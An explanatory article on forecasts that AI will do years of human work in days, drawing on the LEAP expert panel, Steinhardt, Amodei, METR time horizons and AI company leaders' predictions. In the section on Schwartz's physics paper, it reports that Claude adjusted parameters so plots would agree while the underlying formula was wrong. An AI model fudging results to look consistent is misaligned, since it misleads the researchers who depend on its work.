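# Scenarios in which AI completes years of human work in days: how likely experts think they are, and why they disagree

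## What the scenario says

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) for the years around 2030 often include a fast scenario, in which AI systems work almost as independently as people and finish in days or weeks projects that would take people years. One unusually precise version comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The survey also goes to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

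LEAP gives its respondents three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI systems compete with the best human minds and workers, and can surpass them. Autonomous researchers can "collapse years-long research timelines into days, weeks, or months", and their work yields new technologies such as bespoke cancer cures and materials that transform energy storage. People contribute mostly by setting the overall vision. No human freelance software engineer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. A single AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor) writes a novel of Pulitzer Prize standard, adapts it into a two-hour film, negotiates both contracts and launches the marketing, while other agents manage the publishing house and the film studio. Robots can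 enter any home in the world, make the local hot drink, wash up according to local custom and fix any plumbing that fails while they work.

"Days, weeks, or months" covers a wide range of speeds. Under that wording, AI could finish a three-year project in six months, six times faster than people would, or in three days, 365 times faster. Retellings can easily leave out the slower end. For example, Futurism's April 2026 article *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes AI completing years of research "in a matter of days".

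### The slow and moderate futures

Even in the slow scenario, AI writes songs that listeners would rate as equal to a major label's releases, and books a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. The table compares the main items in the three descriptions.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Autonomous lab systems with human assistants make fast improvements, for example in solar cells, but no revolutions | Autonomous researchers finish years-long work in days, weeks or months |
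| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints, alongside human staff | AI can replace nearly the whole team | No human does better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize standard |
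| Errands and management | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Operational projects of several days | Whole companies, at the level of very good chief executives |
| Cars | None drives everywhere unaided | Robo-taxis go wherever a human driver can | Robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
| Household robots | Coffee and dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | The same chores in any US home, at human speed | A wider range of chores in any home in the world, faster than most people |

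The software row gives the clearest measure of the gaps between scenarios, since it states task lengths in human working time. The length rises fivefold, from 8 hours in the slow scenario to 5 working days in the moderate one. The rapid scenario gives no length for software tasks, and its only duration is "years-long", for research. If a project would take one person three years, at about 2,000 working hours a year, that is 6,000 hours, or 150 times the moderate scenario's 5-day job. So the step from moderate to rapid is far longer than the step from slow to moderate, although the three descriptions look evenly spaced.

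The claim about research is also only one sentence in a long scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists and other groups using the same three scenarios, lists five indicators that define them: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Respondents may well expect fast progress on some indicators and slow progress on others, but they are asked to pick the scenario that fits best overall. A future in which AI does years of research in a week but robots still struggle with dishwashers could therefore count as moderate to some judges and rapid to others.

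### The conditions

LEAP attaches conditions to all three descriptions, and they change what the scenario claims.

The scenarios describe what AI systems are able to do, not how widely they are used. The rapid scenario could be true even if regulation, social norms or the slow process of fitting new tools into old organisations kept a capable system out of most workplaces. Expecting hospitals and ministries to take decades to adopt AI is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt the scenario.

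What counts as reliable in the scenario depends on the context, but typically the system must do the task at least as reliably as the people who did it professionally in 2025, so one impressive success among many failures would not be enough.

The cost condition is harder to interpret. The computing must not cost more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". This is clear when the AI and the person take equally long, but ambiguous when the AI does years of work in days. Suppose an AI system takes three days to finish a project that would take a researcher on $150,000 a year three years. If "the same amount of time" means the person's three years, the computing may cost up to $450,000. If it means the AI's three days, the limit is about $1,800, so a system that needs expensive computing to finish quickly could meet the condition on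 the first reading but not the second. Karger and colleagues paraphrase the rule as doing the task as inexpensively as humans do today, which fits the first reading better, and most respondents probably understood it that way.

The institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 which scenario best matches the progress in AI capabilities up to then. The experts' judgement will settle the question, without any test or measurement, and critics have disputed what forecasts of such a vote mean.

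### A scenario is not yet a forecast

A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for people to reason about it, while a forecast estimates how likely something is or when it will happen. The same text can do both, so the two are easy to confuse.

LEAP's panelists generally forecast that the rapid scenario is less likely than not. They also answer other questions on the assumption that it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert predicted economic growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. An expert can give that answer while thinking rapid progress very unlikely.

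Scenarios also tend to include dates, which readers take as predictions. In *AI 2027*, the best-known case, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story of superhuman AI as "one of many possible futures". To prevent misunderstandings, they later added a note clarifying that, at the time of publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI of human-level generality to arrive. Their median estimates, the dates they thought it equally likely to arrive before or after, were somewhat later.

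### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is older than the survey. In June 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which estimates what a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would be like at the end of the decade. It extends the rate at which such models had been improving, with allowance for slowdowns and speed-ups.

He based his estimate of speed on words per minute. People think at about 380 words per minute, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in April 2023, produced about 370. His median estimate for 2030 was five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times. He thought an operator could raise this to 125 times by paying five times as much for each unit of calculation. At that speed, one copy of the model would do a year of human thinking in about three days.

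The amount of work came from a separate calculation about computing power, which people in the field call "compute": the number of arithmetic operations that chips can carry out, or have carried out. Training a model uses a great deal of it. Running the finished model uses far less, so whoever had the machines to train it can afterwards run very many copies. By Steinhardt's reckoning, the compute that went into GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would have been enough to produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, the pieces of text that such models handle, at 1.33 to a word. At the human pace of 380 words a minute, that makes

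$$\frac{9\times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}}{380\times 1.33\ \text{tokens per minute}}\approx 1.8\times 10^{9}\ \text{minutes}\approx 3{,}400\ \text{years}.$$

Each of these years counts all 8,760 hours, including nights and weekends, so the figure would be more than four times higher in ordinary working years. For 2030 he projected 1.8 million of these 8,760-hour years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would do that much work in 2.4 months.

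Steinhardt was much more cautious about how independently models would work. He roughly guessed that the model could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or steer it, which at five times human speed means a person stepping in every several hours. He also noted that physical experiments add costs and delays. He therefore expected the largest effects in fields like mathematics, where the work is thinking and writing, and a proof can be checked from its text alone. In machine learning, he expected models to run the experiments while scientists chose them and judged the results. LEAP's rapid scenario includes autonomous researchers, which goes beyond what Steinhardt expected.

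In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. Given a task that takes hours, days or weeks, it would complete it independently, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His summary was a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay does not make clear whether the length of a task is the time it would take the AI or a person. At 50 times human speed, the AI would do nearly a year of a person's work in a week, whereas it would finish a week of human work in a few hours.

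Amodei did not think such a system would transform everything at once. He wrote that cells and animals grow at their own pace and that many experiments must be done in sequence, so some projects may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. One such project is a cancer cure, which is also among LEAP's examples of what autonomous researchers would produce. He still guessed that more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more.

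Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer. In January 2026, he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune (2026) reported his new estimate that such systems might arrive within one to two years. That moved the early end of his range to about the start of 2027.

### AI systems in late 2026

Much of what people know about current AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems. One benchmark is especially relevant here because it measures tasks by how long they take people. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. METR calls this length the time horizon. In August 2025, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours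 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, at the stricter success rate of 80%.

Later in the year, AI also advanced in less clearly defined work. By November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Getting such forecasts from a team of superforecasters would once have cost a client thousands of dollars and taken weeks. In the same month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) highlighted METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted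 for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that AI had progressed faster than superforecasters, AI experts and the public had predicted.

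## Amount of work, speed and independence: three claims in one phrase

The phrase "years of work in days" combines three claims: that AI will do a large amount of work, finish it much sooner than people could, and need little human help. One of these claims can be true of a system without the others being true.

The amount of work is usually measured in person-years of about 2,000 hours each. Speed is usually expressed as a speed-up, the calendar time people would need for a project divided by the calendar time the AI needs. Independence is how far a system can carry a project without people setting subgoals, correcting errors or judging results. It has no agreed unit, though researchers sometimes count how often a person has to step in.

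The sentence about research in LEAP's rapid scenario covers speed ("years-long research timelines") and independence ("autonomous researchers"), but not the amount of work. A three-year project could be the work of one doctoral student or a thousand engineers. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes all three claims.

The claims are easy to mix up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents by how long a person would need to do them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding about tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. But an agent might finish six hours of human work in twenty minutes, or spend ten hours on it. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research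 organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures the agents' running time in eight-hour blocks, so it does not show how much work they got done.

### A worked example

Suppose a project would take five people four years. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 40,000 hours of work. AI systems can run day and night, so five days give them 120 hours. If $N$ copies of a system work at once, each at $s$ times the speed of a person, they finish in time when

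$$N \times s = \frac{40{,}000}{120} \approx 333.$$

If the work splits perfectly, 333 copies at ordinary human speed are enough. Each copy does 120 hours of work, or three weeks of a full-time job, so none has to handle a very long task. If it splits into only five strands, each strand contains 8,000 hours of sequential work. Extra copies don't help, so each of the five must run about 67 times as fast as a person.

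The speed-up is the same in both cases, four years divided by five days, or about 292. It is larger than 67 because people work only 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so an AI that runs through nights and weekends gains a factor of 4.4 even if it works no faster per hour.

AI companies can already run many copies of a model at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, describes tests in which one lead agent coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could already do. The estimate was speculative, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, but even the low end is over a thousand times the number needed in the example.

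Splitting the work among copies of a model is harder. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes setting 16 copies of an Anthropic model to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each copy could pick a different one to fix. But when the copies tried to compile Linux, a large operating system kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 copies were no better than one.

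Carlini got the copies making progress again by having an established compiler handle most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new one handle the rest. When something broke, the fault lay in the files given to the new compiler, so the copies could work on different bugs again. A clever change of method can therefore raise the number of strands a project can be split into, though in this case a person thought of the change.

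### How fast one copy works

When work cannot be split, the speed of each copy matters. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gives an output speed of 62 tokens per second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 54 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 1.33 tokens per word, that is about 2,800 and 2,400 words per minute.

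People are much slower than Fable 5.1. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers, who read silently at an average of 252 words per minute and talked at 176 to 180. Steinhardt used the usual figure for thinking, 380 words per minute. Fable 5.1 writes about 7 times as fast as people think, 11 times as fast as they read and 16 times as fast as they talk. This is already faster than Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030, which was five times human speed.

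Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. If the model's normal speed is close to its predecessor's, fast mode would reach about 18 times the pace of human thought, still far below 67 times.

Words per minute are also a poor measure of work, because a model may need many more words than a person for the same task. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 62 tokens per second, generating that many takes between 27 minutes and four and a half hours. A model that writes seven times as fast as people think could therefore be anywhere from about twice as fast as a person to less than a quarter as fast. For five such copies to finish the example project in five days, they could use no more than about 3,400 tokens for each hour of human work.

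On other tasks, AI needs far less work or time than a person. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would amount to. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Anthropic's Claude in December 2025, had it run standard cross-checks on its calculations. He thought a student who did not know how to do them might take two weeks over each, and Claude took around five minutes. No single figure therefore describes how fast one copy works. The speed of a whole project depends on the average over all the steps that have to happen in order, including the time spent waiting for programs to run.

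### Some hard cases

A useful definition of the scenario should exclude things that computers have done for decades. The table applies the three claims to four cases.

| Case | Years of work? | Much sooner than people? | Without human help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or chess engine | Yes | Yes | Only within one operation |
| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes, for one step of research | Only within that step |
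| A thousand unrelated one-day tasks, finished in a day | Yes, four person-years | No | Possibly, for a day's work at a time |
| Physics paper written in two weeks with daily steering | Months or years, depending on who would have done it | Yes | No |

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes perhaps five minutes. An ordinary laptop can do a billion such multiplications in a second, which would be about 42,000 person-years of work by hand. A chess engine also examines positions far faster than a person can. Both repeat one kind of operation on a problem that a person has set, and neither has to decide what the next stage of a project should be. The scenario therefore requires more than replacing many hours of human work, which computers have done since the early days of computing.

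AlphaFold is a harder case, since it does something scientists value highly. Determining the three-dimensional structure of one protein in a laboratory has often taken months or years. AlphaFold, built by the AI company DeepMind, predicts the structure from the protein's amino acid sequence, usually in minutes or hours. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. At one person-year each, that would be over 200 million person-years of work, but this figure means little because nobody would have determined most of those structures in a laboratory.

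The output also differs, because a laboratory measures a protein's structure while AlphaFold predicts it, with higher confidence for some proteins than for others. AlphaFold learned to do this from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. People still choose the protein, decide whether to trust the prediction and plan what to do with it. AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can shorten one step of research from years to hours, but it does not show that AI can carry out the rest of the project or that the project as a whole will go much faster.

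An AI that finishes the thousand one-day tasks in a day has done a large amount of work at ordinary speed, because a thousand people could also have finished them in a day. The speed-up is more than a thousand when compared with one person, who would need four years to do the tasks in turn, but a meaningful comparison has to be with a sensibly sized human team. Much current AI use may be of this kind. OpenAI estimated that by May 2026, 80.6% of the individual users it sampled had given Codex, its coding agent, at least one request worth more than 30 minutes of human work. Millions of such requests add up to many person-years, even if none of them is part of a long project.

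Schwartz's paper was one long project, a difficult calculation about the debris from particle collisions, and it took two weeks. He estimated that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student, and that AI sped up his own research tenfold. Pattison's article for Harvard, *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, gives about four months for Schwartz and up to two years for a student. The phrase "two years of work in two weeks" therefore compares a professor using AI with a student, and much of the gap comes from the professor's experience.

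The AI clearly did not produce the paper independently. When Schwartz asked the leading models to write it from a single prompt, they all failed. Claude then produced a professional-looking draft within days, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree, and the formula underlying the whole paper was wrong. Schwartz needed hours to find that error and ended up checking every step himself.

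Steering on this scale also limits the speed of large projects. Suppose agents did the 40,000-hour project in pieces that would each take a person eight hours, and half of the pieces needed one intervention, roughly the rate OpenAI reported for its longer tasks. Finishing in five days would then take 2,500 interventions, or about one every three minutes around the clock. If each took ten minutes, they would keep three or four people busy at all times. A single supervisor working eight-hour days would need 52 working days, so the project would take at least that long.

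### The argument for the scenario

To conclude that AI will meet all three claims by about 2030, one has to accept four premises:

1. The tasks AI can do will grow until they are years long, measured by how long people would need for them.
2. AI will carry such tasks with nearly as much independence as a skilled person.
3. The parts of a project that AI cannot speed up will not set the pace of the whole.
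4. All this will happen by about 2030, either because current trends continue or because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The first premise is needed even though 333 copies could share the example project in three-week pieces. Someone has to divide the project sensibly, notice when the pieces no longer fit together and change the plan, and that job lasts as long as the project does. If people do it, the AI has done the amount of work claimed, but not independently.

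The second premise goes beyond the first, because a system may complete very long tasks when someone has defined them well and can check the answer, yet fail when the task is poorly defined or the answer is hard to check. This premise does not require AI to work entirely alone. Skilled employees also ask for clarification, and in LEAP's rapid scenario people still set the overall vision.

One can accept both of these premises and still reject the third. An AI system might run a drug project by itself but still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. AI research could face similar delays. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and it thinks the supply of computing power may also matter more. How much such delays matter depends on whether one takes "days, weeks, or months"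 to mean days or months. An experiment that takes two months rules out finishing a three-year project in days, but not in three months.

In August 2025, METR (2025) judged that if recent trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on challenging projects lasting months in under a decade. That could be as late as 2035, and the scenario involves years of work rather than months, so progress would probably have to speed up from the trend METR saw then for the scenario to happen by 2030.

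The other route is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR noted that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the loop had already begun at Anthropic, and that one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within one to two years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would work under human supervision. This route still depends on the second and third premises. AI research is a long project with experiments to wait for, so the loop can run at full strength only if AI first becomes independent enough in that field and the experiments don't hold it back.

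## How likely experts and official bodies say it is

Experts who estimate the odds usually give the rapid-progress scenario a 5% to 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030. Several leaders of AI companies expect comparable systems sooner, while the official reports that describe such a future give no odds. These views are hard to compare because people answered different questions at different times, and most of the surveys predate the evidence from late 2026.

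### Odds for the end of 2030

LEAP first asked its panel about the three scenarios in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that, on average, the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The median answer for the rapid scenario was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%. Only about one expert in ten gave it 50% or more.

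Strictly speaking, the panelists were estimating what share of LEAP's experts will pick each scenario in December 2030. Murphy and colleagues first described the 23% as a chance, but changed the wording after an objection recorded in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Superforecasters gave a lower average of 14%. Members of the public gave 26%, slightly more than the experts, though on LEAP's other questions about AI progress the public mostly expects less than the experts do. For example, the median member of the public thought AI would score 50% on a hard mathematics benchmark by 2030, while the median expert thought it would score 75%. The public's estimate may be higher here because people who are unsure how to divide 100% among three options tend to divide it fairly evenly, which raises their estimate for an unlikely option towards a third.

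The Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It approached computer scientists with highly cited work or top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI or sit on a standing panel of prominent US economists, staff of companies that build the most advanced models or have raised a great deal of money, and researchers at think tanks. Participants could also recommend others. From a pool of about 4,200 people, 339 (roughly 8%) completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry participants work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

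Because so few people accepted, those who did could easily differ from those who did not, and in two respects they clearly did. Some 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the original pool. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and it funds much work on the dangers of AI. Only 8% of those who accepted worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of the pool. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving some answers more weight than others, and also gave the four fields equal weight, but the main results hardly changed.

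That is partly reassuring, but weighting can correct only for characteristics that the institute recorded, such as age, employer and education. A professor who regards all forecasts of AI as hype may well decline to make any, and adjusting for her age or employer will not make up for her missing opinion.

The experts' field made little difference to their answers. Murphy and colleagues compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on every question about AI progress, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists as a group were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work in AI, and experts within each field disagreed widely.

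In their written explanations, panelists who gave the rapid scenario high odds mostly pointed to the steady improvement of recent years and to the possibility that AI will improve itself. Those who expected slow progress doubted that large language models can become reliable enough, or thought that energy, computing power and training data would run short. Almost everyone worried about robotics, including a roboticist who expected sensors and communication delays to limit robots however good their software became.

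Some of the disagreement, though, is about which scenario description fits a forecast rather than about the forecast itself. Two panelists used the same trend in METR's time horizon to conclude that, by around 2030, AI would be doing software tasks that take people weeks or months. One counted that as the moderate scenario, and the other gave it as a reason to expect the rapid one. A third expected rapid progress in most fields but moderate progress in robots, and had to choose a single scenario to cover both.

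Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the same scenarios to five other groups: academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Their survey took eight hours on average, compared with a median of 44 minutes for each of LEAP's first three surveys, and the experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. When someone's forecasts contradicted one another, the researchers offered that person a chance to revise them.

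This thoroughness left Karger and colleagues with a small sample. They contacted 4,866 experts and, after screening, had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. For most purposes they merged the last two groups into one, which they called AI experts. The table shows their results alongside LEAP's.

| Group | When they answered | Average for the rapid scenario | Middle half of answers |
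|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | 23% | 10–30% |
| LEAP superforecasters | Summer 2025 | 14% | 5–19% |
| LEAP public | Summer 2025 | 26% | 12–35% |
| Economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | 14.0% | 7–20% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | October 2025 to February 2026 | Lower than for slow or moderate | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | October 2025 to February 2026 | 12.6% | 5–15% |
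| Public | October 2025 to February 2026 | 18.1% | 5–25% |

The superforecasters in the two surveys nearly agree, but the experts differ. Half of the AI company staff and policy researchers in the later survey gave the rapid scenario between a 5% and 20% chance, a range clearly below LEAP's. Because the later estimates were lower, rising confidence in AI cannot explain the gap. Small samples may explain some of it, and eight hours of thinking about economic history may make people more cautious than 44 minutes would.

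Although these economists gave the rapid scenario low odds, on average they thought it more likely than not that by 2030 AI would at least be able to do almost any freelance software job of up to five days. They gave the moderate scenario 47.4% and the slow one, in which AI falls short of this, 38.6%.

### What they expect if it happens

Karger and colleagues also asked how fast the US economy would grow in each scenario. With no assumption about AI, the median forecast in every group was about 2.5% a year up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, the experts expected around 4%. Economists were at the lower end, forecasting 3.3% a year in the second half of the 2020s and 3.5% in the second half of the 2040s. AI experts forecast 3.7% and 5.3% for the same periods.

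These figures are modest for a world in which no human software engineer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform a machine. They are also modest beside some of the theoretical work that Karger and colleagues review. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, estimate about a 50% chance of growth far above historical rates by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. The economists do expect large changes in work and wealth. They think the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, and that the richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth.

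The odds economists give the rapid scenario have little influence on their overall growth forecast. They expect growth in the late 2040s to be 3.5% with rapid progress, which they give a 14% chance, and 2.5% overall, which implies about 2.3% in the remaining cases. Raising the odds from 14% to 50% would then lift the overall forecast only to about 2.9%. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it is consistent with a more careful analysis in the study. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and much less about how soon it will exist. An economist who dismisses the idea of an AI boom may therefore think the rapid scenario is as likely as other experts do.

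LEAP's two surveys of mid-2026 took the same approach and gave no new odds for the scenario itself. One covered benefits such as health and economic growth. The other, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the probability of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The median expert also expects reported US cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 50% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Estimates of risks like these, unlike estimates of growth, depend heavily on how likely the scenario is.

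### Forecasts of dates

Many surveys ask when a certain kind of AI will arrive, rather than how likely it is to arrive by a fixed date. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition.

LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, set a strict standard for the AI system. It must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year, assuming this happens.

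According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the probability at 80%. The median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

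These dates are hard to reconcile with the forecast for the rapid scenario. Experts in 2025 gave that scenario a 23% chance by the end of 2030, while experts in 2026 in effect gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039. One would expect AGI to come first, because the rapid scenario requires robots that can work in any home in the world, while this definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows a higher cost.

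The wording explains at least part of the difference. The rapid scenario only has to fit better than two alternatives, whereas a single occupation in which AI falls short is enough to rule out AGI. The AGI question also requires a majority of the panel to agree, but the 23% forecast for the rapid scenario would be accurate if about a quarter of the panelists chose it in 2030, even though most would have chosen a slower one.

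The same survey asked when the rapid scenario will arrive, but the institute's highlights summary leaves out the answer. It does show that respondents came to expect AI to be more important. In 2025, LEAP asked how important AI will have become by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Nine months later, the experts who answered both times had raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters had raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89. If opinion about the rapid scenario shifted in the same direction, the 23% is now somewhat out of date.

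The institute also asked when an AI system will succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. In the slow scenario, AI completes about half of the software jobs of that length. So for 2030, the typical expert forecast software abilities above those in the slow scenario and well below those in the moderate one.

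That looks cautious. Before the survey closed, METR's 80% time horizon had passed three hours, and one LEAP panelist had inferred from earlier METR data that it grows between fourfold and tenfold a year. Even at the lower rate, the horizon would grow from three hours to eight in about eight months.

The largest survey of AI researchers is older still, dating from autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that they gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches about 16% in 2030, close to the probability economists later gave the rapid scenario.

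The researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, nearly 70 years later than for tasks. Both questions were about what machines could feasibly do, so PYMNTS's explanation for the gap, that society will be slow to adopt the technology, does not fit. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together. The researchers evidently found the idea of automating a whole occupation much harder to accept.

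The predicted date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the same team's 2022 survey. Since opinions shifted that much in one year, they may have shifted again in the three years since.

Users of public forecasting sites predict earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 users of Metaculus, one of the largest such sites, put a 25% probability on AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was about 50 years away. TechBullion is not a careful source (it gives the 2023 researchers' date as 2040 instead of 2047), and Metaculus uses its own definition of AGI. Still, the difference from LEAP's experts is well over a decade, which is too large to be a reporting error. People who forecast AI in their spare time may expect more of it than people recruited by an institute.

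### What AI company leaders forecast

Murphy and colleagues compared their panel's answers with what the heads of leading AI companies had said up to August 2025. TechBullion reports several statements from early 2026, mostly in paraphrase.

| Who | When | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
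| | January 2026 | AGI within a few years | Possibly 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, probably during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person, then almost certainly smarter than all people combined | End of 2025, then 2030 |
| | January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities, in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
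| | Early 2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI | 2030 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks, in 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 |

Few of these statements describe years of work done in days. Suleyman's would be true even if AI worked only at the level and pace of an ordinary professional. Whether Altman's does depends on what he means by AGI. Amodei's forecasts come closest because of how he defines powerful AI. In March 2025 his company told the US government that it expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027.

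Only two of the leaders gave a probability. Musk put the chance of AI smarter than all of humanity by 2030 at about 100%, but he has already had to move an earlier forecast of AGI from 2025 to 2026. Hassabis's 50% is more useful because it can be compared with the survey results. It is more than twice the average probability that LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario for 2030. It also covers less than that scenario, since his definition of AGI concerns cognitive abilities and leaves out the scenario's household robots.

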